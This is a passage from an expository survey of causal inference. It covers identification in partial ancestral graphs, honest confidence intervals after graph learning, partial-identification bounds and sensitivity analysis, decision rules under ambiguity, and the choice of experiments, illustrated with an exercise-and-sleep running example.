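If there may be hidden common causes, the learned graph is a partial ancestral graph. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, developed an algorithm that identifies more effects in such graphs than the best adjustment method then available. In 2022, they and Adèle Ribeiro published a version of the do-calculus for partial ancestral graphs, in which a rule applies only if the separation it requires holds in every graph in the equivalence class. They also gave an algorithm for calculating effects, including those within subgroups. They proved both the calculus and the algorithm complete, so if the algorithm fails, no other method can determine the effect from the same graph and data.

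Suppose a survey records distance to the nearest gym, exercise, mood and sleep. Distance is independent of mood, and it is independent of sleep given exercise and mood. There are no other independences. The partial ancestral graph is

distance o→ exercise ←o mood, with exercise → sleep ← mood

We can identify the effect of exercise on sleep by adjusting for mood. The argument used for the Y structure also rules out a hidden common cause of exercise and sleep.

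The effect of distance on exercise is not identifiable, because a hidden common cause, such as income, might explain some or all of the association. If hidden common causes were impossible, the arrow from distance to exercise would be certain, and the effect would equal the ordinary conditional probability of exercise given distance.

*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) extends this line of work to samples affected by selection bias.

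### Mistakes in the learned graph

All these results assume the correct equivalence class, but an algorithm that learns the class from a finite sample can get it wrong, and the graphs in the wrong class can all agree on a wrong effect. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, the learner returns a graph with a false collider, and no other graph is in its class, so IDA would report a single value of zero for the effect of tiredness on sleep, which is wrong.

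Maathuis and colleagues note that, in finite samples, one set of tests may also imply an arrow from X₂ to X₃ while another implies the reverse. Their software keeps the later result, so the answer can depend on the order in which the variables are listed.

Another problem is "double dipping", the term *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) uses for learning the graph and estimating the effect from the same data. Suppose the only possible arrow runs from X to Y, the true effect is 0.1, and the standard error is also 0.1. A learner that keeps the arrow only if the estimate is significant at the 5% level keeps it in about 17% of samples. In those samples, the estimate is at least 0.196 in absolute value, nearly twice the true effect, and the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 84% of the time.

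### Honest confidence intervals

*Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* adds random noise to the learning step, so that the chosen graph depends less on chance variation in one sample. This allows confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage. However, Zhao (2026) points out in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* that these intervals target a quantity that depends on the selected graph, which may not be the true effect if the graph is wrong.

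*Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) instead constructs a confidence set for the true effect. Its method runs the learning algorithm many times with randomly varied test results, screens the resulting graphs, and combines the confidence intervals from those that remain. The combined set has the correct coverage in large samples. Zhao notes that this guarantee is pointwise, meaning it holds for each fixed distribution, rather than uniform.

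Zhao asks how long an interval must be to keep its coverage across all the systems the researcher considers possible. The analysis covers linear Gaussian systems without hidden common causes, under k-triangle-faithfulness. The main example has the same structure as the gym survey. The researcher knows that distance influences exercise and that sleep comes last, but not whether mood influences exercise or the reverse.

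Suppose exercise and mood have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each unit of exercise improves sleep by 0.2 with mood held fixed, and each unit of mood improves it by 0.6 with exercise held fixed. The total effect of exercise on sleep is 0.2 if mood influences exercise, and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 if exercise influences mood. Distance to the gym can distinguish these cases because it is independent of mood only if mood influences exercise.

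If distance barely affects exercise, this test has almost no power. An honest interval must then cover both 0.2 and 0.5, however large the sample, while an interval computed from the known graph would keep shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. Zhao calls such a weak edge *malignant*. A weak edge between exercise and mood is *benign*, because the two possible effects move closer together as the edge weakens. The honest interval then only needs to be longer than the known-graph interval by a bounded factor.

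Perković's condition is the main test for telling benign weak edges from malignant ones. Without the arrow from distance, the path exercise — mood → sleep starts with a plain line, so the effect is no longer identifiable and the edge is malignant. Zhao also checked graphs with five variables and found that in 8,186 of 8,426 cases with a benign weak edge, an honest interval could be essentially as short as the ideal one in large samples. These results assume that only one edge is weak at a time, apart from some special cases with two.

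Even with a benign edge, if a researcher picks one graph and reports its ordinary 95% interval, that interval can contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. In one version of the gym example, worst-case coverage in large samples is at most 89% if the researcher chooses the graph that fits its independence test better, and at most 73% if the researcher keeps a default graph unless a test rejects it.

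Much of the extra length at a malignant edge comes from requiring a single interval. Zhao proves that the researcher can instead report the separate intervals from all the candidate graphs, and that their combined length still shrinks as the sample grows. In the gym example, the researcher might report an effect of either 0.18 to 0.22 or 0.48 to 0.52. A single interval would have to run from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes values between 0.22 and 0.48 that neither graph supports.

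## Bounds on effects that cannot be determined

If only a few candidate graphs remain and none has hidden common causes, an effect can take only a few values, such as the 0.2 and 0.5 in the gym example. Once hidden common causes are possible, the values that fit the data usually fill an interval. *Partial identification* means finding the range of values that a quantity takes across all models compatible with the data distribution and the assumptions. The smallest and largest values are the *sharp bounds*. An *outer region* contains this range but may also include values that no compatible model produces (Molinari 2020, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*). It is often easier to calculate than the sharp bounds and can be enough to show, for example, that a policy does no harm.

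### Bounds without assumptions about causes

In the exercise table, half of people exercise. Of these, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the rest. If everyone exercised, the people who already do so would sleep as they do now, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the share of good sleepers. The survey contains no information about how the other half would sleep if they exercised. Perhaps none of them would sleep well, or perhaps all of them would, so

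0.4 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) ≤ 0.9

By the same reasoning, the share would be between 0.1 and 0.6 if nobody exercised. The effect of exercise is the difference between the two shares, so it lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both extremes are possible because the two sets of unknown outcomes belong to different people. The calculation assumes that one person's exercise doesn't affect another person's sleep.

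James Robins and the economist Charles Manski derived these bounds independently, according to Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*. For any two yes/no variables, the bounds simplify to

−P(X ≠ Y) ≤ effect of X on Y ≤ P(X = Y)

These two probabilities add up to 1, so the interval always has width 1 and contains zero. Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The survey halves that range, but no survey of X and Y alone can establish whether X raises or lowers Y.

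The interval is wider if people choose among more than two treatments, because when someone chose a third treatment, we observe neither of the outcomes we want to compare. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the interval is infinite.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

If we assume that exercise never worsens anyone's sleep, the lower bound rises from −0.2 to 0. The upper bound stays at 0.8 because exercise already makes nobody's sleep worse in the model that produces that bound.

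We might also assume that people who choose to exercise would, on average, sleep at least as well as the others if everyone exercised, and also if nobody did. The effect is then no larger than the raw difference, so the upper bound falls to 0.6.

This second kind of assumption can determine the sign of an effect by itself. Richardson and colleagues describe a hypothetical study, adapted from Robins, in which 1,400 of 2,000 HIV patients choose to take the drug AZT. Of these, 500 die, as do 500 of the 600 who don't take it. Without assumptions, the drug's effect on the risk of death lies between −0.7 and 0.3. If the patients who chose AZT were at least as likely to die as the others would be under the same treatment, the upper bound falls to −0.48, so the drug must reduce the risk of death.

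An *instrument* is a variable Z that influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a lottery gives half of the people in the exercise survey a free gym membership, with these results:

| | Exercise, sleep well | Exercise, sleep badly | No exercise, sleep well | No exercise, sleep badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
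| Losers | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

Averaging the rows reproduces the original table. Among winners, 61% exercise and sleep well, and 20% do not exercise, so between 61% and 81% would sleep well if all of them exercised. For losers, the range is 19% to 99%. A fair lottery makes the two groups alike, so the share for the whole population must lie in both ranges, and so between 61% and 81%. Similarly, between 19% and 39% would sleep well if nobody exercised. The effect of exercise is therefore between 0.22 and 0.62.

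| Assumption | Effect of exercise on sleep |
|---|---|
| None | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Exercise never worsens sleep | 0 to 0.8 |
| The same, and exercisers are no worse at sleeping than others | 0 to 0.6 |
| The lottery is a valid instrument (no other assumption) | 0.22 to 0.62 |
| Sleep does not influence exercise, and they have no common cause | 0.6 |

If winning the lottery puts nobody off exercise, the remaining uncertainty comes from the people whose exercise does not depend on the result. Twenty percent of people exercise even if they lose, and another 20% do not exercise even if they win, so the data show each group's outcomes only with exercise or only without it. The other 60%, known as *compliers*, exercise only if they win. For them the lottery works like an experiment, and the average effect is 0.4. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026)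 derives the bounds by filling in the most extreme possible values for the missing outcomes.

In *Instrumental Variables* (2014), the economist Guido Imbens calls Manski's approach principled but objects that researchers have often reported only the bounds. Two data sets can give the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect among compliers, so Imbens suggests reporting the estimated effect among compliers as well as the bounds.

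### Sixteen types of people

Intersecting intervals in this way does not always give sharp bounds. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, explain a method that does, which they developed in the 1990s. The hidden variable that influences exercise and sleep could be anything, including a combination of many factors. But it matters only through how each person would respond. There are four ways in which exercise can depend on the lottery (always, never, only after winning, only after losing). There are also four ways in which sleep can depend on exercise (always good, always bad, good only with exercise, good only without). Every person therefore belongs to one of 16 types, and the method has four steps:

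1. Give each type an unknown probability. The probabilities cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. They are the same for winners and losers because the lottery is fair.
2. Write each number in the data as a sum of these probabilities. Winners who exercise and sleep well, for example, come from four types. They exercise either always or only after winning, and they sleep well either always or only with exercise. The four probabilities must add up to 0.61.
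3. Write the effect in the same way, as the share of people who sleep well only with exercise minus the share who sleep well only without it.
4. Find the smallest and largest values of the effect that satisfy all the equations. This is a *linear program*, a standard problem that software can solve exactly.

We can add further assumptions as constraints. For example, to assume that exercise never worsens sleep, we set to zero the probabilities of the four types who sleep well only without exercise.

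In the lottery example, this method again gives bounds of 0.22 to 0.62. Balke and Pearl also invented an example in which the bounds contradict the raw association. A company mails free samples of an antacid to a random 10% of households. Of the people who take the antacid, 50% develop ulcers, compared with 26% of those who do not. Yet the bounds show that taking it lowers the average risk of ulcers by 15 to 23 percentage points.

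Richardson and colleagues report the bounds for a 337-person trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, and 38.8% of the drug group did not take it. The outcome was a fall in cholesterol of at least 28 units. In the drug group, 47.3% took the drug and had this outcome. In the placebo group, 91.9% did not have this outcome. The lower bound is 0.473 + 0.919 − 1 = 0.392, and the upper bound is 0.780. So if everyone took the drug, the share of people with a fall this large would be between 39 and 78 percentage points higher than if nobody did.

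As Richardson and colleagues point out, this ignores sampling error. If the two groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the lower bound is roughly 0.04, which leaves little doubt that the drug works. The interval is 0.388 wide, which is the share of people in the drug group who did not take the drug.

### Data that refute an instrument

An instrument has to satisfy assumptions that data cannot confirm but can sometimes refute. Suppose 60% of lottery losers neither exercise nor sleep well, and 50% of winners sleep well without exercising. If the assumptions hold, at least 60% of people would sleep badly without exercise and at least 50% would sleep well without it. These shares add up to more than 100%, so an assumption must be false. Either the membership affects sleep in some other way, perhaps because the gym has a sauna, or the lottery was not fair.

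Pearl derived the general condition, the *instrumental inequality*, in 1995. For each value x of the treatment, add up the largest probabilities of each outcome across the values of the instrument. The total cannot exceed 1:

Σ_y max_z P(Y=y, X=x | Z=z) ≤ 1

*Causal Bounds and Instruments* (2012) lists the four inequalities that follow when all three variables are yes/no. In the cholestyramine trial, they require that the share of people who improved without taking the drug be no higher in the drug group than in the placebo group. The shares were 7.3% and 8.1%, so the data narrowly satisfy the inequalities. In a trial of this size, chance could have reversed the order.

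Passing the test is weak evidence. If the gym membership improved sleep slightly through the sauna, the inequality would usually still hold, but the bounds would be wrong.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers often start from an estimate that assumes no hidden common cause, then ask how much hidden confounding would overturn it, a method called *sensitivity analysis*. Richardson and colleagues trace it to a 1959 argument by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues that if smoking did not cause lung cancer, some hidden factor would have to be at least as strongly associated with the cancer as smoking is.

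The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to a ratio of risks. If an outcome is R times as likely with treatment as without it, where R is above 1, then

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

Exercisers are four times as likely as non-exercisers to sleep well, so E is about 7.5. To explain the whole association, a hidden cause would need a risk ratio of at least 7.5 with both exercise and sleep, or a larger ratio with one if its ratio with the other is smaller. The job with regular hours in the common-cause model meets this requirement because it is nine times as common among exercisers and makes good sleep seven times as likely.

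Two other models limit how strongly hidden factors can influence who gets the treatment. In the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's model, two people with the same measured characteristics can differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ. In the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, a person's odds can differ by at most a factor Λ from the overall odds for people with the same measured characteristics. In the exercise table, half of people exercise, so the overall odds are 1 and everyone's odds must lie between 1/Λ and Λ.

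| Λ | Effect of exercise on sleep |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden common cause) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| No limit | −0.2 to 0.8 |

If Λ = 2, at least a third of people of each type exercise, and at least a third do not. Exercisers who sleep badly make up 10% of the population, so non-exercisers who would sleep badly if they exercised make up at most another 20%. At least 70% of people would therefore sleep well if everyone exercised. By the same argument, at most 30% would sleep well if nobody did, which gives the lower bound of 0.4.

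Exercise must therefore improve sleep on average unless hidden factors can change the odds of exercising by a factor of four or more. We cannot tell from the data whether they do. Sensitivity analysis lets researchers consider how strong a hidden cause is instead of whether one exists, and experts on sleep may be better able to judge its strength.

### Automated bounds

The same approach works for larger systems. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) shows that if every measured variable has finitely many values, a hidden variable with finitely many values can replace the original hidden variable, whatever the graph. But when a system contains several independent hidden variables, the probability of a combination of types is a product of unknown probabilities, so the problem becomes a *polynomial program*, which is much harder to solve.

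The number of types also grows quickly. A yes/no variable with four yes/no causes can respond to them in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways.

Autobounds, software by Guilherme Duarte and colleagues, builds the polynomial program automatically. It then repeatedly splits the space of possible models into regions and discards those that cannot contain the smallest or largest effect. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes that the bounds are valid even if this procedure stops early, though they may be wider than necessary.

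Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, shows how to tell from the graph whether a single linear program is enough to compute the bounds. The result covers systems in which each group of variables connected by hidden causes has at most two hidden causes. Bellot's software also lets researchers combine assumptions, including Rosenbaum's and Tan's sensitivity models. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats the results of a possible experiment as additional constraints and measures how much they would narrow the bounds.

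Neural networks can also search for the extreme models, for example by training one copy of a network to maximize an effect and another to minimize it. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, tested two earlier neural methods on small systems with known bounds. In the systems with a simple instrument, the average error in each bound was between 0.09 and 0.19, which could easily hide whether an effect is positive or negative. Larger networks had larger errors. Autobounds was exact on these systems, but it did not fully converge on two others, and in one of them its bounds were off by about 0.14 and 0.17.

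Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a conflict between fitting the data exactly and making the network's effect as large or small as possible. They weight the second goal by a factor λ. The correct bound is the limit as λ approaches zero, but training becomes unreliable there, so they train at several moderate values of λ and extrapolate the resulting bounds linearly to λ = 0. In one case, the true bounds were −0.427 and 0.361. Extrapolation gave −0.430 and 0.363, while the networks without extrapolation gave about −0.450 and 0.388.

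Across all their tests, the average errors were between 0.01 and 0.03. But their method lacks the guarantee that Autobounds provides. If a neural search misses the most extreme model, the interval is too narrow and may not contain the true effect.

### Choosing when the interval contains zero

Suppose a planner knows only the original exercise table and wants as many people as possible to sleep well. The planner could make everyone exercise, stop everyone from exercising, or leave people alone. Leaving them alone would keep the share who sleep well at 50%.

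*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) compares several rules for such choices. The *maximin* rule picks the policy with the best worst-case result. The *minimax-regret* rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far a policy's result falls short of the best policy's result under the same true model.

| Policy | Lowest possible share of good sleepers | Largest possible regret |
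|---|---|---|
| Everyone exercises | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nobody exercises | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Leave people alone | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under maximin, the planner leaves people alone, while under minimax regret, the planner makes everyone exercise. The planner can reduce the maximum regret further by making a random 80% of people exercise and stopping the other 20% from exercising. If exercise has the largest possible benefit, this policy loses 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 compared with making everyone exercise. If it does the most possible harm, the policy loses 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 compared with stopping everyone. No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. Manski shows that the minimax-regret rule generally mixes two actions in this way when either could be the better one.

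Such rules can lead to strange decisions. In one case from *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), the best rule under a related criterion is to ignore the data and treat exactly half of the population.

A common objection is that bounds are too wide to guide action. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the no-assumption bounds "not informative", although they are half as wide as the range that would be possible without data. Richardson and colleagues expect bounds to be largely uninformative when treatment can change over time, because the data then include only a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes.

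Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a wide interval accurately reflects what the data and credible assumptions imply. Researchers can always get a precise answer by assuming more, but if they cannot defend the assumptions, the result is what Manski calls "incredible certitude". Manski also rejects picking the simplest model that fits, knowing of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A planner can choose a policy without first deciding which model is correct.

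The exercise example supports this last point, but it also shows that the choice can depend as much on the planner's rule as on the data. Both rules are sensitive to extreme models. The lower bound of −0.2 requires that exercise harm 20% of people and help nobody. A planner who finds that absurd can rule it out by explicitly assuming that exercise never worsens sleep. Making everyone exercise is then at least as good as either of the other two policies in every remaining model, and the two rules agree.

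## Experiments and changing environments that separate the rivals

Observations alone may leave a wide range of possible effects, but new kinds of data can narrow that range by ruling out some rival models. A controlled experiment is the most direct way to do this. Data from places or groups that differ naturally can also help if the researcher relies on an assumption in place of experimental control.

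### What one experiment removes

*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) defines equivalence relative to a set of experiments. Two graphs are *interventionally Markov equivalent* for that set if they can produce exactly the same combinations of distributions across the experiments in it. The set may contain only one or two experiments, so equivalent graphs may still disagree about other interventions.

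Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and v-structures and, for each experiment, still have the same adjacencies after we delete every arrow into the variables it sets. This theorem requires each variable to be left alone in at least one data set, which passive data guarantee. Without passive data, an experiment on exercise could not distinguish "sleep influences exercise" from "the two are unrelated", because randomising exercise makes them independent in both cases.

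For the exercise–sleep–concentration class X — Y — Z, the deletions leave these arrows:

| Experiment on | Chain | Fork | Reverse chain | Most graphs that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, X | X → Y → Z | Y → Z | Y ← Z | 2 |
| Sleep, Y | Y → Z | X ← Y → Z | X ← Y | 1 |
| Concentration, Z | X → Y | X ← Y | X ← Y ← Z | 2 |

As the three graphs' predictions already showed, only an experiment on sleep separates them all.

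These experiments replace a variable's usual mechanism completely. A *soft intervention* only changes the mechanism, as when a gene-editing treatment reduces a gene's activity without switching it off. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) proved in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* that soft interventions leave the same equivalence classes as complete replacements do, provided passive data are available and the researcher knows which variables each intervention targets.

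Suppose better mattresses raise the share of people who sleep well from 50% to 65%, though exercise may still affect sleep. In the chain, the share who exercise stays at 50% and the share who concentrate well rises to 62%. In the fork, both shares rise, to 59% for exercise and 62% for concentration. In the reverse chain, of these two shares, only the share who exercise changes. These different results distinguish the three graphs, just as a full experiment on sleep would.

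Passive data matter more for soft interventions than for full ones. Without passive data, a full experiment on exercise and another on sleep are enough to show which influences the other, but two soft interventions are not. If exercise influences sleep, one soft intervention changes the distribution of exercise, and the other changes how sleep responds to exercise. No mechanism stays the same across the two data sets, so a model in which sleep influences exercise fits them equally well.

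### How many experiments are enough

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) count the experiments needed to identify any graph on n variables. They assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no selection bias, no causal loops, and enough data in each experiment to find every independence.

If an experiment randomises one variable in a pair, it shows whether that variable directly influences the other. If it randomises neither, it shows whether an arrow joins them, but not necessarily the direction. If it randomises both, it provides no information about the pair, because it removes any arrow between them. In the worst case, each pair needs two experiments, either one that randomises a single variable and one that randomises neither, or two that each randomise a different variable of the pair.

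If each experiment can randomise only one variable, n − 1 experiments are enough for n variables, for any n above two. In the worst case all n − 1 are needed, even if the researcher chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the previous one. The worst case is a complete graph in which the researcher starts with the last variable in the causal order, since randomising that variable affects no others.

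Randomising many variables at once, independently of one another, takes far fewer data sets than randomising one at a time. For example, eight variables can be labelled 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in some digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other, which tests the direction of influence. Variable 111 is randomised every time, so a fourth data set, with no intervention, is needed to show which variables influence it. For n variables, log₂(n) + 1 data sets, rounded down to a whole number, are enough. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 instead of 999.

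The number of experiments needed depends on how many variables each one can randomise. With 64 variables, a researcher needs 63 experiments if each randomises a single variable, 19 if each can randomise up to eight, and 7 if there is no limit.

The counts hold only if there are no hidden common causes. If randomising exercise does not affect sleep, for example, a hidden common cause could still explain their association, so the researcher would need to randomise sleep too.

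The counts also leave out sample size. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2013) shows that, in linear Gaussian systems, even one observation per experiment can be useful. Each observation provides information about all the equations that the experiment left unchanged, so a single model can combine observations from different experiments.

### Choosing the next experiment

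Passive data usually determine the direction of some arrows already, so a researcher may need far fewer experiments than in the worst case. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) gives two rules for choosing them. The rule for randomising one variable at a time picks the variable that leaves the fewest plain lines in the worst case. In X — Y — Z, that variable is sleep, in the middle, because randomising it leaves no plain lines, while randomising exercise could leave one.

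The class of the earlier 100-variable chain has 100 members. An experiment on a variable near the middle shows whether the arrows begin there, to its left or to its right, so it rules out at least half of the members. Repeating this with the remaining members always identifies the correct one within six experiments.

If any number of variables can be randomised together, the other rule is to find the largest group in which plain lines join every pair, and to choose the experiment that shrinks this group the most. In the 100-variable chain, the largest such group is a pair. Randomising every second variable tests the direction of every line, so one experiment is enough. Hauser and Bühlmann proved that if the equivalence class is known correctly, this rule always finds the whole graph in the fewest experiments that can guarantee it.

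A Bayesian researcher can also take account of how probable each graph is. Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, compare the problem to the game Twenty Questions, in which a good question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Their method chooses the experiment whose answer is most uncertain, as measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(answer) log₂ p(answer)

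The answer could be, for example, the list of variables that respond to the intervention. If the chain, fork and reverse chain are equally probable, an experiment on sleep has three equally probable answers, so H is 1.58 bits. An experiment on exercise has only two, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so H is 0.92 bits. If the researcher had ruled out the fork, both experiments would provide the same information, and the cheaper one would be better. The method assumes that each candidate experiment would produce unlimited data, which avoids simulating thousands of possible results.

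Sometimes the researcher cares more about achieving a particular outcome than learning the complete graph. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for choosing experiments that help find the intervention whose average result is closest to a target, such as a desired cell state. The method's theoretical guarantees cover linear models with a known graph.

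### Environments that nobody controlled

Suppose the chain is true, and a researcher has surveys from two towns. Half the people in Town A exercise, compared with 80% in Town B, where gyms are cheaper. Nothing else differs. The researcher wants to find the causes of sleep but does not know any of this.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that tests every set of possible causes. A set passes if sleep depends on it in the same way in both towns.

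| Set | Share who sleep well in Town A | Share who sleep well in Town B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 68% | No |
| Exercise | 80% with exercise, 20% without | 80% with exercise, 20% without | Yes |
| Concentration | 90% with good concentration, 10% without | 95% with good concentration, 19% without | No |
| Exercise and concentration | The same as in Town B for every combination | The same as in Town A for every combination | Yes |

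The method reports only the variables found in every set that passes, which here means exercise. Apart from errors in the tests, the set of true direct causes always passes, so any variable the method reports must be a direct cause. With tests at the 5% level, the probability of reporting any false cause is at most 5%, and this guarantee does not require faithfulness.

Instead of controlling conditions, the researcher assumes that the towns differ in no way that changes how sleep responds to its direct causes. The basic method also assumes that sleep shares no hidden cause with the other variables. The researcher does not have to know what differs between the towns. If Town B also had quieter bedrooms, none of the four sets would pass, which would show that something was wrong.

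The method often identifies no causes. If the two towns were identical, for example, every set would pass, including the empty one. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) notes that identifying all the causes typically requires either very many environments or further assumptions, such as assumptions about nonlinear effects.

Other methods use the same differences to learn the whole graph, even when nobody knows which mechanisms changed. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which adds a variable for the environment and looks for arrows from it to the variables it affects. The chain can explain the differences between the two towns with one change, in how many people exercise. The fork would need changes in two mechanisms and the reverse chain in three, and these changes would have to match exactly to leave the apparent effect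 of exercise on sleep unchanged. The approach assumes that such coincidences do not occur. It also assumes that the variables do not influence the environment, as they would if good sleepers tended to move to Town B.

Many small groups can serve the same purpose as a few large environments. Observations within a group are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, although they may depend on one another. Suppose each member of a household exercises with probability 0.9 in half of all households and 0.1 in the other half. Sleep matches exercise with probability 0.8 in every household. Pooling the data from all households gives the original exercise table, which cannot show the direction of the arrow.

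The household data can separate the model in which exercise influences sleep from the one in which sleep influences exercise. Take two members of a household, Ann and Ben. If Ann exercises, Ben exercises with probability 0.82, whether or not Ann sleeps well, as expected if exercise influences sleep. If sleep influenced exercise instead, then once we knew how Ann slept, we would learn nothing more about Ben's sleep from her exercise. But when Ann sleeps well, Ben sleeps well with probability 0.69 if she exercises and 0.31 if she does not.

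Here we assume, in place of experimental control, that the mechanism for the cause and the mechanism for the effect vary independently from household to household. A new baby could violate this assumption by reducing both exercise and sleep for everyone in the home.

### Participants selected before the experiment

Even controlled experiments can mislead a learning algorithm if the participants were selected before the treatment. Luo and colleagues describe a trial for patients with Alzheimer's disease. In the general population, blood glucose and hearing are independent, and both range from 1 to 2 on some scale. Both contribute to the disease, and only people whose two values total at least 3 enter the trial. The treatment lowers glucose by 0.5 and does not affect hearing.

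The trial correctly shows that lowering glucose leaves the distribution of hearing unchanged, but the relationship between the two variables changes. Untreated patients with a glucose level of 1.5 have hearing values of at least 1.5, since otherwise they would not have entered the trial. Treated patients with that level started at 2, so their hearing can take any value from 1 to 2. A standard algorithm detects that the treatment changed how hearing depends on glucose but not the distribution of hearing. The same pattern would appear if hearing influenced glucose, so the algorithm returns that false conclusion.

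Luo and colleagues represent each affected variable twice, before and after the intervention. Selection depends on the earlier values, and the same noise terms influence both the earlier and later values. Adding an ordinary selection variable to the graph would not fix the error, because it would represent selection after the intervention.

In their second example, the true causal chain is that shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests. An ecologist studies only fields with many pests, then plants more shrubs in some of them. Given the number of birds, shrubs and pests are independent before the planting but dependent afterwards, as if shrubs also reduced pests directly. Without selection, an intervention could never create such a dependence. Selection also makes it impossible, in general, to tell which variables an unknown intervention targeted directly.

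Luo and colleagues developed an algorithm that allows for this kind of selection, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes. In simulations with 5,000 selected cases, on average more than 70% of the arrows it reported were correct in most settings, compared with generally less than 65% for existing methods. An experiment on hearing would also resolve the first example, because it would leave glucose unchanged.

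### Stopping when the remaining models agree

Most of these methods try to find the true graph. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, stop earlier, once the remaining models agree about every action that matters. Suppose a researcher can intervene only on exercise and finds no effect. The fork and the reverse chain both remain possible, but they predict the same results for every intervention on exercise, so the researcher doesn't need to choose between them for this purpose.

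Their procedure, *Interventional Separation Selection*, requires a list of allowed interventions, a cost for each, and a cost limit. It has four steps:

1. Start with every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
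4. Repeat until no intervention within the cost limit separates any two remaining candidates.

If the true model is among the candidates and the results are exact, step 3 never discards it. When the procedure stops, the remaining candidates agree with one another, and therefore with the true model, on every allowed intervention within the limit. The researcher can check the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true.

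Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise it selects the third. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, digits of 5 or more are reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a network can find the label from either shape or colour.

Ordinary image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either changing its colour or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of these edits. A rule based only on colour differs for about the same share, so the networks had evidently learned to use colour. Training on more images of the same kind did not help. With 60,000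 training images in which one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3%.

To test the procedure itself, the researchers built 18 networks that process each digit separately and reduce it to a single internal number. The candidates were different accounts of how these numbers depend on shape and colour. There were infinitely many candidates, but the researchers could check the stopping condition exactly. They treated two predictions as the same if the output probabilities differed by at most 0.05.

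On the 15 networks that the candidates were designed to describe, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 allowed, with a cost limit that permitted only modest colour changes. Random interventions with the same stopping test had a total cost more than eight times as high. The researchers checked every certificate by carrying out all the allowed interventions. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true account was among the candidates.

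The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. In the other three networks, the internal number for the pointer had no effect on the output, because a separate part of the network read the pointer. Every candidate wrongly implied that changing this number could change which digit the network selected. The procedure looks only for interventions on which candidates disagree, so it may never detect a mistake that they all share. With direct changes to the internal number allowed and the cost limit raised to 1, 97% of runs on these networks ended with a false certificate. With only changes to the image allowed, the certificates were correct, because the candidates could still describe how the network responded to images.

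Trying allowed interventions at random can expose such mistakes. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the false certificates. The number of checks needed depends on how often the certified models are wrong. If they are wrong about 5% of the allowed interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error.

The test networks were also unusually easy to examine because each digit had its own internal number. In ordinary networks, information about a digit may be spread over many units, and researchers would first have to work out which combination of units to change. Finding the least demanding intervention that separates two models can also take exponential time in the worst case.

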